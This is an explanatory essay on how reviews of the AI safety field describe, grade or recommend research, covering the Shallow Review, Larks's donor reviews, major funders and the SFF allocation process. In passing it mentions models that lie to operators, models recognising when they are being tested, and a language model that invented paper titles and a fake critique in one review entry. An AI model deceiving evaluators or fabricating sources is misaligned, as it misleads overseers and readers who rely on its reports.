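# Describing versus grading research in reviews of the AI safety field

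## What reviews of AI safety research are and who writes them

AI safety research is work on preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, especially harm their makers did not intend. Somewhat more than half of the people in the field do technical work. They test whether a model will deceive its operators, study a network's internals to work out what it has learned (interpretability), look for training methods that make models behave as intended (alignment), or build monitors and restrictions designed to work even if a model is untrustworthy (control). The rest work on laws, company rules and international agreements.

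A field review surveys the whole field's research over some period, often a year. The need for such reviews has grown with the literature. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, together accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025, and much safety work appears only as blog posts, preprints or company reports.

Donors need a survey because most of them cannot interview researchers and would not know which questions to ask. New researchers need one to find out who is already working on an idea, and whether anyone has tried it and given up. In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, Gavin complained in 2023 that the field had no common knowledge of what everyone was doing, or of what they had abandoned and why. Governments have a different problem, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the evidence dilemma. Officials may entrench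 measures that do not work if they act early, but they leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A survey lets them see how much is known so far, though it does not resolve the dilemma.

### Describing, grading and recommending

A descriptive review reports who is doing what and why, without rating the work. A graded review says how good or promising each piece of work, approach or organisation is. A funding recommendation says where additional money should go.

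Take an invented project, Lantern, whose staff train small classifiers on a language model's internal activity in order to catch it lying. A reviewer could write any of these sentences about it:

- Describing: "Lantern, a team of four with a budget of $900,000, builds lie detectors that developers could use to monitor deployed models, and published two papers this year."
- Grading: "Lantern's detectors caught kinds of lies that were absent from their training data, which no rival group managed, and its two papers were among the year's best on deception."
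- Recommending: "Donors should give elsewhere this year, because Lantern has three years' spending in the bank and a newer group doing nearly as good work will run out of money in June."

A review can grade a group's research highly and still recommend giving the group nothing, because the recommendation depends on budgets as well as quality. Another donation to an excellent group may achieve little if someone else has already paid for everything the group can do.

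The sentences also differ in what a reader needs to check them. Anyone can check the description in an afternoon by comparing it with Lantern's papers and accounts. To check the grade, a reader must also know the rival groups' papers and accept the reviewer's idea of what makes a paper good. Checking the recommendation requires the finances of at least two organisations and a guess about what other donors will do.

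Description also involves judgement. Gavin conceded that even a list of links is subjective. Someone has to decide what to include and which research agenda it belongs to (a line of work, often spread over several groups, that shares a method or an aim). The 2023 list also opened with an editorial in which Gavin guessed, with low confidence, that the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks "probably has its share of people by now", and suggested a few places to donate. These are mild recommendations in a document that is otherwise as descriptive as any in the field, so the three labels fit individual sentences better than whole documents.

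### The main reviews

From 2016 to 2021, Larks, a pseudonymous author with a background in institutional investment, published a yearly review for donors of the organisations working on AI safety. Larks judged each organisation's output against its budget. The series is the clearest case of a graded review of the whole field.

The Shallow Review began as Gavin's list in 2023, and its third edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, came out in December 2025. Gavin distinguished it from Larks's reviews at the outset, writing that it was not primarily meant to direct donations. Entries give a short summary, a theory of change (the steps by which the work would reduce risk), some names, and an estimate of full-time staff. The 2023 entry for Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms in a network during training, puts its staff at 10 and its resources at $145,000, and links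 to several critiques, including one by the group itself. Gavin also listed five criteria for judging an organisation, taken from the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, such as whether its command is trustworthy and whether it keeps secrets well. Gavin declined to score anybody on these criteria, and many entries have a question mark where the score would go.

The *International AI Safety Report* is a consensus assessment, written by a large group of experts, that sets out what the group can jointly support and where experts disagree. World leaders mandated it at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The second edition, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, including an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. It is not mainly about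 safety research. One section covers technical safeguards, and most of the rest covers what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how companies manage the risk.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July 2026, gives funders more direct guidance. It sets out the research problems that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries prioritized after a meeting that May. Casper and Mindermann present it as a complement to the *International AI Safety Report*, not as a policy document, but hope it will inform research funding. The priorities are problems rather than research groups. For instance, the contributors judge the science on AI-generated sexual images of children to be comparatively mature and say that standards and adoption are holding up progress. A funder could use that judgment, but it evaluates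 a topic rather than anyone's work.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of scientists and experts from all five United Nations regions, published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. The report's findings cover seven domains, from economics and human rights to AI risk management. Its main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report should be ready for a second conference in May 2027.

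Of these, only Larks's series set out to grade named organisations, and it has ended. Grading continues, mostly inside the organisations that fund the research.

### The funders, and why the field's size matters

The biggest of them by far is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving (2025) described the change as a new name for the same mission. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a couple whose fortune is from Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

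The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, SFF gave about $35 million in 89 grants in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving. It makes small grants ($5,000 to $200,000) to individuals and new projects. The bulletin estimates that the fund gives roughly $3 million a year and has one full-time employee, but cautions that it has not published a payout report for a long time.

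By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied around 70 percent of what the listed funders gave in 2025. Its share should fall to a little over half in 2026 as newer money comes in. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, may direct $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, perhaps $250 million. These numbers are rough and partly guesses, and some grants appear twice because one funder gives through another. The eleven funders together have roughly 110 full-time people working on AI safety, roughly 70 of them at Coefficient Giving.

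The field they pay for is also small. About 1,100 people worked full time at dedicated AI safety organisations in 2025, though that figure misses many academics. The field's size causes much of the difficulty in reviewing it. Somebody who knows a line of work well enough to grade it probably has collaborated with the people doing it, has competed with them for a grant, or hopes to work for them. An anonymous reviewer may be easy to recognise. And where one funder supplies most of the money, a harsh grade could cost a group its budget if the funder's staff believe it.

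This is also true of consensus assessments. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and co-signed the message that accompanied the UN panel's report. Casper and Mindermann also worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, Casper in the writing group and Mindermann as scientific adviser to Bengio. The overlap is innocent, since few people have the knowledge and patience for such work, but a reader who finds the same conclusion in all three documents should not count it as three independent opinions. The Shallow Review has a financial tie to Coefficient Giving, which paid for the 2025 edition.

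The field may be becoming less close-knit. Only about 150 of 954 safety papers from the 2026 conferences had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth is coming from researchers outside that circle. These researchers could be reviewers with fewer ties, but it is unclear whether many would want to spend months reading and rating a field that is not quite their own.

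### The dispute over neutral reviews

People who favour grading argue from the reader's needs. A donor with $10,000 can learn what exists from the 2025 Shallow Review, which has some 800 links, without learning which of two lie-detection groups does better work. If reviewers who have spent months on the literature don't choose, they leave the choice to someone who has spent an evening on it. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* praises Larks for moving from summaries to a view of where individual donors might give, which it describes as far more difficult than summarising a year's research. That difficulty may be part of the reason so few people attempt it.

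An exchange among grantmakers in the spring of 2026 gives the complaint some support. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by a Coefficient Giving employee, argued that philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but very few people could vet the projects. It said a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. In the comments, Scott, who has sometimes evaluated applications for SFF, named five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use, and asked why they were still short of funds if money was so plentiful.

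The author gave mostly mundane reasons. Some groups want a wider mix of funders, some could use more money but not well enough to clear Coefficient Giving's bar, and others are waiting in a queue. But the author also knew of specific information that counted against some of SFF's recent grantees, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same decisions. The author would not comment on particular groups. Another commenter replied that it would be very useful if Coefficient Giving told SFF which reason applied to which applicant. Grades therefore exist and affect funding, but it seems that even a fellow funder does not always see them, let alone a small donor.

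Defenders of neutral reviews can draw the opposite conclusion from the same exchange. Experienced people, some with access to private information, still disagreed about the same groups, so a reviewer working from public documents is unlikely to do better. Gavin warned that nobody, including the compilers, had read all the material in the 2023 list, and that the list probably contained more than ten false claims. Each entry in the 2025 edition got about two hours of work, which is enough to describe what a group is attempting but hardly enough to judge whether it is succeeding. Grades produced at that speed would be noisy, and probably also biased, because the graders and the people they grade share employers, funders and friends.

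Public grades can also affect relations between groups that have to work together. Gavin left Yudkowsky's criteria unscored, explaining that the point was to remind readers how little they often know about each other, not to disparage anyone. Mistakes in a description are also easier to correct than mistakes in a grade. The 2025 edition listed three pieces of work by AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, under titles that did not exist, and someone from the company supplied the real titles in the comments. A group that thinks its grade is too low has no similar list to post, and its objection will look self-interested even when it is right.

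## Deciding whether a review should describe, grade or recommend

People who want reviews to grade research are usually thinking of donors, while those who want plain description are often thinking of researchers trying to learn what the field contains. A reviewer can avoid much of this dispute by first deciding who will use the review and for what.

### Three readers

A physicist who has just finished a doctorate and wants to work on AI safety needs a wide range of options, with enough detail about each to see whether her skills fit, and the main objections. A ranking could serve her badly, because most newcomers who read it will apply to the same few groups, and it may soon be out of date. Gavin wrote in 2023 that the live agendas had changed completely in five years. Plain description can also fail her if it mentions the six people working on an idea but omits the three earlier groups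 that tried it and gave up.

A donor with $50,000 to give by the end of the year needs a recommendation. After reading descriptions of 70 agendas, he will probably choose a name he already knows or the summary that sounds best. Grades would help him more, but without funding advice they could lead him to Lantern, the invented lie-detection project, which already has plenty of money. Recommendations also go out of date fastest. Advice to support a newer group because its money runs out in June is out of date by July, whereas descriptions of Lantern and the newer group should stay roughly right for a year.

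A minister has to defend her decision to people who dislike it, so she needs facts that her opponents will also accept. A review that ranks research groups gives those opponents something easy to attack. If the top group employs the reviewer's former student, they will argue about that connection instead of the evidence. A reviewer who makes a recommendation would also take over part of the minister's job, because the choice between a slower AI industry and a riskier one depends on what voters want, and safety researchers know no more about that than anyone else. But a review that only describes the research is no use to her, because she has to know whether the safeguards that companies rely on stop people from misusing a model. To answer that, the reviewer has to grade the evidence, which can be done without grading any group.

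*Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics* (2012), by the political scientist Roger Pielke, offers a useful vocabulary for these differences. Pielke asks the reader to imagine helping a visitor who wants somewhere to eat. In American Scientist's account of the example, a pure scientist would explain what a healthy diet contains, and a science arbiter would wait for factual questions, like a hotel concierge. An issue advocate would steer the visitor towards a favourite restaurant. An honest broker would describe all the restaurants and let the visitor choose. Pielke defines the honest broker's work as "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", as quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*.

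By that test, a descriptive review is the work of an honest broker, a funding recommendation is the work of an advocate, and grades fall somewhere between. An honest broker can tell the visitor which restaurants are expensive and which failed a hygiene inspection, as long as the broker treats every restaurant the same way and lets the visitor decide how much hygiene matters. A broker who gives each restaurant a single overall score makes that decision for the visitor.

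Open advocacy does little harm, since readers can allow for it. Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, also describes a stealth issue advocate, who hides advocacy behind a façade of science. A reviewer might do this by writing two grudging lines about a rival agenda and ten about her own, then calling the review a neutral survey. Pielke adds that honest brokers are sometimes unnecessary, for instance when advocacy groups together cover all the available choices. Such full coverage seems unlikely in AI safety, where a large company has a press office and a group of two people may not have a website.

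### Whether pure description is possible

Some philosophers would say that nobody can be a completely neutral broker, because deciding what counts as a fact already involves values. They are arguing against the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values may guide which questions scientists study and how society uses the answers, but should play no part in deciding whether the evidence supports a claim.

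Richard Rudner attacked the ideal of value-free science in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a moral question. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Heather Douglas gives two examples in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Emergency departments accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Courts accept the opposite kind of error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

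Rudner considered only the last step, when a scientist accepts or rejects a theory. Douglas argues that the same problem comes up much earlier, even in recording the data. Her main example is a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting a doubtful slide as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and encourages strict regulation, while counting it as healthy has the opposite effect. One industry-sponsored re-examination helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

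A field reviewer also faces doubtful cases. Suppose Lantern has published nothing for ten months. If the reviewer calls it inactive while its staff are finishing a large paper, Lantern may lose recruits and donations. A newcomer may waste weeks on an application if the reviewer calls it active after the staff have left. Research into Lantern won't settle how many months without a publication justify calling a group inactive.

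Reporting the uncertainty and letting the reader decide does not avoid the question of how careful to be. If the reviewer writes that there is a 70 percent chance that Lantern is inactive, somebody still has to decide, as Rudner argued, that 70 percent is a good enough estimate. Douglas adds that researchers often cannot make the estimate at all. Epidemiologists, for example, rely on death certificates, and nobody has a good idea how often the certificates are wrong about rare cancers.

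Gregor Betz has defended the ideal more carefully, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his model. He argues that scientists can hedge a claim, by giving a range or stating an assumption, until nobody could reasonably doubt it, and then they have no value judgment left to make. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* objects that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. Hedging can also put a claim beyond reasonable doubt but make it useless to readers, as in "Lantern's detectors may catch some lies in some models."

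In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele concedes that critics were right about Rudner's original argument, but rebuilds it for scientists who advise policymakers. Steele argues that these scientists have to make value judgments for practical reasons. A reviewer who writes for donors or ministers is in much the same position. Most specialists now reject the value-free ideal, although the philosopher Matthew Brown cautions that the consensus is not complete.

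A reviewer cannot describe a field without making some value judgments, but adding a much bigger one may still do harm. Treating ten months' silence as inactivity involves one judgment, which the reviewer can state in a sentence, whereas calling Lantern the third-best group in the field involves dozens that most reviewers could not list.

Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence a claim needs, but must never replace the evidence. She also wants scientists to state their values openly, since this makes it easier to see where they disagree and why. A review can follow both rules. If the reviewers publish their test for calling an agenda inactive (say, no public work in twelve months and no reply to an email), a reader who finds it too harsh can discount the label. Different reviewers applying it would also produce nearly the same list, which Douglas thinks is one proper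 meaning of "objective".

But part of her argument favours grading. She objects to leaving outsiders to weigh the consequences, because often only the scientists know where the errors might be. Before the first atomic test in 1945, several physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe worked out that the chance was negligible. Few people outside Los Alamos could have thought of the danger, let alone dismissed it. Similarly, a reviewer who has read Lantern's papers may be the only person to notice that every test used the same small model. A donor cannot allow for that weakness if the reviewer omits it to be polite or neutral.

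### Implicit grades in the Shallow Review

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* is a good test case because its reviewers tried to limit their judgments, yet several parts of it still act as grades. They call themselves non-specialists in almost all of the work they cover. They spent about two hours on each of some 70 agendas, or roughly 140 hours in total, not counting the time spent collecting links. They wanted to help people look things up, learn the existing critiques and find someone better informed to talk to.

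The clearest example of an implied grade is the "graveyard", a list of work that the team knows to be inactive. In 2025 it included half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and an agenda called Science of Evals. Readers will probably assume that the listed work failed, but an agenda can also end because its founder changed jobs or a grant ran out. The list does not give reasons, which a newcomer would find more useful than the names. The team did contact people from most of the quiet agendas to ask whether it had missed anything, and it kept a separate list for organisations that were active but had published no technical safety work that year, such as Conjecture. The review also aims to track things that "didn't pan out", which is an explicit grade because somebody has to decide what panning out would have meant.

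A review that lists critiques of a research agenda is grading it with other people's judgments. The entry on iterative alignment, which covers the training most companies use to improve a model's outputs, links to eight general critiques. The entry on hyperstition studies, a small agenda that examines whether stories about AI in the training data shape how AI systems behave, has none. The difference probably reflects how many people have examined each agenda. By the team's estimates, more than 500 people work on iterative alignment "in some sense", and at most ten on hyperstition. A reader who counts critiques will therefore rate popular ideas lower than obscure ones. The team also warns that technical critiques are fairly rare and that it probably covers them poorly.

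Reviewers also have to choose which critiques to include. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* wanted one by the researcher Adam Gleave removed, saying it diluted the more thoughtful critiques. Gleave had said he was sceptical of some theoretical work but had not given his reasons. An expert's unexplained doubt is still at least weak evidence, which is a reason to keep it. But many entries give only a critic's surname and a link, so readers who don't follow the link can't tell a passing doubt from a detailed rebuttal.

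Staff estimates describe the size of an agenda and don't grade it, although readers may treat them as grades. One donor will see a large staff as a sign that well-informed people believe in an agenda, while another will conclude that it needs no more money. The estimates are also very rough. The team puts control at 5 to 50 people and the monitoring of models' written reasoning at 10 to 100, so someone looking for neglected work cannot tell whether either has a handful of researchers or dozens.

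The team also guessed which of thirteen alignment problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) adds up the guesses. Twenty-nine agendas address the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over properly to new situations. None addresses the problem that a plan for solving alignment might be too complex for people to check. "If it succeeded" is a hedge of the kind Betz recommends, because it lets the team say what an agenda is for without predicting whether it will work. Whether the zero is a gap that somebody should fill, as it appears to be, depends on the list of problems, which comes from a single researcher and reflects one view of the field.

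Some of the grading is explicit. The catalogue credits research on emergent misalignment with "a stream of exciting work". (Emergent misalignment is when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely.) The catalogue also says that Chinese companies "often don't attempt to be safe". A table of five large AI companies includes a row that averages safety scores from three outside raters, with results from 17 to 51 percent. This average gives each rater equal weight, which is a decision about whom to trust.

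Leaving work out of a review is also a way of grading it, and the one readers are least likely to notice. The team collected more than 2,000 links and included about 700 in the review. They say that omission is not strong evidence against a paper or researcher, and admit that the review mostly captures work that people can already write up as papers. An early idea that its inventor cannot yet explain well is likely to be missing, in which case a donor who relies on the review won't hear about it.

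### The separate editorial

In 2023, Gavin Leech's opinions appeared at the top of the list. By 2025 they had grown to about 6,000 words, and he published them separately as *AI in 2025: gestalt*, with a warning that they were subjective impressions.

The editorial's main judgment about safety is that the world's de facto strategy is to stack techniques that everyone admits are weak on their own. Companies train models to give better outputs, put filters around them and monitor what gets through, hoping that one layer will catch what another misses. This could work well if the layers fail in different circumstances, but badly if the same trick defeats them all. Gavin complained that outsiders cannot tell which is true because the companies do not disclose the whole stack. Testers who attack the systems do not learn which layer stopped them, and outside researchers mostly study one technique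 at a time.

Gavin was just as direct on other subjects. He thought the newest reasoning models seemed less inclined to misbehave than older ones but more dangerous when they did, though the evidence for both claims was getting weaker because models increasingly recognised when they were being tested. He considered the year's great safety discovery to be that bad behaviours are correlated in current models, and he thought this was good news on balance because developers might be able to shift them all towards good behaviour together. He found gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of society bit by bit without any AI rebelling, an exciting way to look at the problem but "not a core safety agenda".

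Gavin declined to estimate the net change in safety over the year, the figure many readers would most like to have. Calculating it would mean taking the year's growth in dangerous capabilities, then subtracting the part of that growth that makes models easier to align and the combined effect of the best safeguards in use. "But I can't," Gavin wrote. That seems right, because nobody outside the companies knows the full set of safeguards. Gavin was willing to give other uncertain numbers, and guessed in the same editorial, with low confidence, that a real increase in general ability accounted for about a fifth of the apparent progress in 2025.

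Publishing the opinions separately makes them easy to label and ignore. Someone who thinks Gavin is wrong about gradual disempowerment can still use the catalogue, and the other people who built it do not have to agree with the editorial. This is close to what 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* proposes in place of Pielke's honest broker. The essay borrows the idea of a "thoughtful partisan" from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. A thoughtful partisan admits that all analysis serves somebody's interests and values, but wants to help people solve a problem together rather than narrow their choices.

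The split does little to help the donor with $50,000, because the editorial mostly judges AI companies, their models and the overall strategy. It does not systematically compare research groups or suggest where to give, as the 2023 editorial briefly did.

### The invented titles

A neutral entry can still be wrong. The catalogue's entry for AE Studio was as restrained as any other, but it contained three invented titles, including "Learning Representations of Alignment" and "Engineering Alignment: A Practical Framework for Prototyping 'Negative Tax' Solutions". The links led to real work. The commenter who reported the problem called the titles plausible-sounding composites of the company's themes.

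The entry also listed a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which apparently nobody had written. The link was a placeholder with "example-critique" in the address. This mistake was more serious than a wrong title, which only wastes a few minutes, because an invented critique could persuade a donor that someone had studied the company's approach and found it dangerous.

The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the text, and the placeholder makes that likely. The team had used language models to filter links, extract details about papers and do some of the final formatting. It reported giving them one simple task at a time and watching the results closely, and it had asked roughly 60 outside people to look over the draft, but the errors still got through. Someone with no expertise in AI safety could have found all of them by opening the four links and comparing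 the titles.

The team has since corrected the entry. The post and the website's version, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, now list AE Studio's three real papers, including *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. The team removed the invented critique without replacing it, so a reader cannot tell whether the approach has no critics or the team has not found any.

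Similar mistakes remain elsewhere in the post. The entry on synthetic data credits a paper on inoculation prompting (asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards) to Said Boulite and colleagues, while another entry credits it to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. The synthetic data entry also credits *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* to Haotian Jiang, although what looks like the same paper appears elsewhere under Jiaxin Wen's name. The entry's own list of researchers includes Wichers and Wen but not Boulite or Jiang. AE Studio's titles came to light because someone who knew the company's papers read the entry, which an academic who has never heard of the Shallow Review is unlikely to do.

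## Grading research and recommending where to give money

Anyone advising donors has to judge the research and then work out which groups could use more money. Larks did both every year, alongside a job and family life. His last review, from December 2021, is still the most complete public attempt to do this for the whole field.

### Larks's procedure

Larks compared his role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies for investors. The last review covered work from December 2020 to November 2021.

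He first collected each organisation's papers for the year, crediting a joint paper to the first author's organisation. He mostly ignored outreach, because nobody can say who deserves the credit when interest in AI safety grows. He relied mainly on public documents, partly because he thought inside information always favours an evaluator's friends. This also let readers check most of what he wrote. He emailed the organisations a few simple questions too, but he knew he was missing a good deal, because researchers did much of their arguing in private documents.

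He then wrote a few sentences on each paper, in which he usually explained the idea and often gave an opinion. One paper, by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, described a system that learns by imitating a teacher and asks for help when it is unsure what the teacher would do. Larks wondered whether the system would learn too slowly and doubted one of the assumptions behind its safety guarantee, but he called the paper excellent. He dismissed one governance paper as "heavy on buzz words", and thought it was a mistake to ask machine-learning engineers to manage the effects of their products on jobs. He generally did not check proofs, and he trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly.

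Comparing this output with budgets was harder. Larks had no formula for it and said that he weighed productivity against resources by judgement. Simply counting papers would have been misleading. The AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together for short research projects, spent $29,665 in 2021, and Larks listed one paper under its name. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute spent $415,000 and had six pieces, or about $69,000 each. By this measure the camp was more than twice as efficient, but Larks valued it mainly for bringing people into the field, and one of the institute's six pieces was a statement condemning the attack on the US Capitol. Using judgement was sensible, but a reader with the same papers and budgets could not reproduce the result.

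Secret research was another difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did mostly mathematical work on how to reason about intelligent agents, spent around $7.5 million in 2021 and published little of its research. Donors who pay for work they cannot read may end up supporting people who are doing nothing, but refusing to fund it encourages researchers to publish ideas that could help someone build a dangerous system. Larks had given MIRI little credit for a secret programme launched in 2017. MIRI announced in December 2020 that the programme had been a disappointment, so his caution did no harm in that case.

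Before publishing, Larks sent draft sections to at least 22 organisations, including several funders. Readers still found small errors in the published version. He had placed Anthropic, which was not on his list of organisations consulted, in Berkeley instead of San Francisco. Lightcone Infrastructure had received a draft, but someone there later pointed out that he had left out half its name.

### The reserves calculation

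Larks also wanted to know how urgently each organisation needed money, so he estimated how long it could keep going without any new donations:

years of reserves = (cash + pledged funding) ÷ next year's planned budget

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which hires staff and buys services for university research groups, had about $2.4 million and planned to spend about $2.0 million in 2022, so it had enough for 1.2 years at that rate. AI Safety Support, which coached people at the start of their careers, had about $440,000 and planned to spend $650,000, so it had enough for about 0.7 years. Without new donations, it would have run out of money around the end of August.

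Larks was sceptical of charities that wanted much more than 18 months of reserves. A charity with a year's money in December, plus whatever it raises that month, has some margin before it asks again the following winter. Money beyond that could pay for useful work elsewhere. He also thought that large reserves let an organisation drift from its purpose, since it no longer has to persuade donors to support it. By this standard, BERI and AI Safety Support could make a reasonable case for donations. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, could not, because it had roughly $11 million and planned to spend about $1.75 million, which gave it more than six years of reserves.

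Larks called these figures "suggestive only". One reason for caution is that the budget is a plan, and an ambitious plan makes an organisation look short of money. AI Safety Support had spent $170,000 in 2021. At that rate its $440,000 would have lasted 2.6 years, past the 18-month mark. The 0.7 therefore reflects the organisation's planned growth at least as much as its risk of closing. A donor should ask whether the growth is a good idea before treating the number as a sign of need.

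An organisation may also be unable to spend its money where the donor wants. Rethink Priorities, a research consultancy, had about $5.5 million but had earmarked only about $400,000 for its work on the long-term future, which included AI. It tentatively planned to spend at least $1.5 million on that work in 2022. Dividing its total funds by its total budget would have hidden this gap.

Pledges are also less reliable than cash. Larks expected the FTX Foundation, which was about to start giving away profits from a cryptocurrency exchange, to make large and thoughtful grants. The exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, and a charity that had counted on the foundation's pledges would have had much smaller reserves than the formula showed. A similar risk exists now. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both have a lot of their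 wealth tied to AI. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on the draft reported getting an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, but would have guessed higher. If Chen is right about the two funders' wealth, such a fall could make many groups lose their pledges at the same time.

### Why the best research may be a poor place to give

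Dividing output by budget shows how well an organisation used its money on average, but a donor needs to know what the next gift would add. Suppose Lantern, the invented lie-detection project, produces two good papers for every $100,000 it spends, and the newer group produces one and a half. Lantern is the better research group, but it already has so much money that another $100,000 would change little. The same gift would keep the newer group running past June, long enough to write one and a half papers that it otherwise could not.

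Larks faced this problem in practice. He thought an increasing share of the best work was coming from companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which ordinary donors could do little to help. Several of the strongest nonprofits already had enough money for their plans, and others did not disclose enough information for him to judge them. He had been very impressed by past research from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, but the university had temporarily stopped it from raising money, so the institute could not share its finances.

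Donors cannot always avoid the problem by specifying what a gift is for. BERI let them choose which university group to support, but Larks guessed that a small donor's choice might make no difference. If somebody gives $5,000 for one group, BERI can move $5,000 of its own money from that group to another.

### The choice in cipher

Larks ended the review by saying where he would give his own money, but he wrote that passage in rot13. This cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so A becomes N and N becomes A. He wanted readers to weigh the evidence and reach their own conclusions before they saw his, and the cipher kept them from reading his answer by accident. Anyone can decode the passage in seconds with a free website.

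Larks chose the Long-Term Future Fund, and BERI was probably his second choice. He thought the fund's support for individual safety researchers was extremely valuable, and wanted it to have enough money for skilled people to make a career out of its grants. When he asked organisations whom they would fund other than themselves, the fund was the most popular answer by a wide margin.

He would not call this a recommendation. He had conflicts of interest, some of which he could not disclose, and told readers that this was "just where I am donating this year". The distinction is honest but probably had a limited effect, because a busy donor who has read comments on dozens of organisations will be tempted to copy the reviewer anyway.

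Readers also had difficulty checking the choice, because the fund told donors too little, a fault the same review criticised. The total on the fund's website was out of date by about eight months, 55 grants and $3.5 million. Larks had seen better information in private and considered it adequate. He had also gone through the fund's grants for the year and estimated that 85 percent of the money went to projects he would have supported himself. That estimate is useful evidence of how far he and the fund's managers agreed, but weaker evidence of whether the projects worked.

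### Why the series ended

Larks later explained that the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work", and that he had never known how many people they were helping. The reviews got plenty of votes on the forums where he posted them, but so did posts that took much less effort. Some donors told him, sometimes years afterwards, that the reviews had influenced them, but they rarely said by how much. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, which Larks learned of only long afterwards.

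In the 2021 review, Larks wrote that he was spending more time gathering scattered information and less time analysing it, and that he hoped to hire a research assistant. Somebody from Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, later offered to pay for the missing 2022 and 2023 editions, but the series did not resume, so money seems not to have been the main obstacle by then. A reviewer could probably fix the lack of feedback fairly easily by asking readers each spring where they gave and what they would have done without the review.

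### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides this work among several evaluators, called recommenders, and uses a computer for the final arithmetic. It calls this method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

Each recommender reads applications, talks to some of the applicants and draws a curve for each application showing the value of each additional dollar. The recommender chooses the value of the first dollar, the point where another dollar would be no use, and how steeply the curve falls in between. Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much he would like each of them to direct. The recommenders read each other's notes, argue in meetings and revise their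 curves.

The software then hands out the money in small amounts, $1,000 at a time in the version used in 2021. It gives each amount to the recommender Tallinn currently values most, and passes it on to the applicant that recommender currently values most. It then moves along both curves and repeats this until the money runs out.

In this small example, the recommenders are Ruth and Omar, and the applicants are Lantern and the newer group, here called Plumbline. The software hands out $50,000 at a time to keep the arithmetic short. The table shows how much each recommender values a dollar in each successive $50,000 that an applicant receives, whoever the money comes from.

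| Applicant's total so far | Ruth: Lantern | Ruth: Plumbline | Omar: Lantern | Omar: Plumbline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| $50,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| $100,000 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| $150,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Tallinn has $200,000 to give and trusts Ruth and Omar equally, so they take turns allocating $50,000 at a time. Ruth gives her first $50,000 to Lantern because she values a dollar at 10 there and 5 at Plumbline. Omar gives his to Plumbline. Ruth now values another dollar at 5 for Lantern and 4 for Plumbline, so she chooses Lantern again. Omar chooses Plumbline again, and each group ends up with $100,000.

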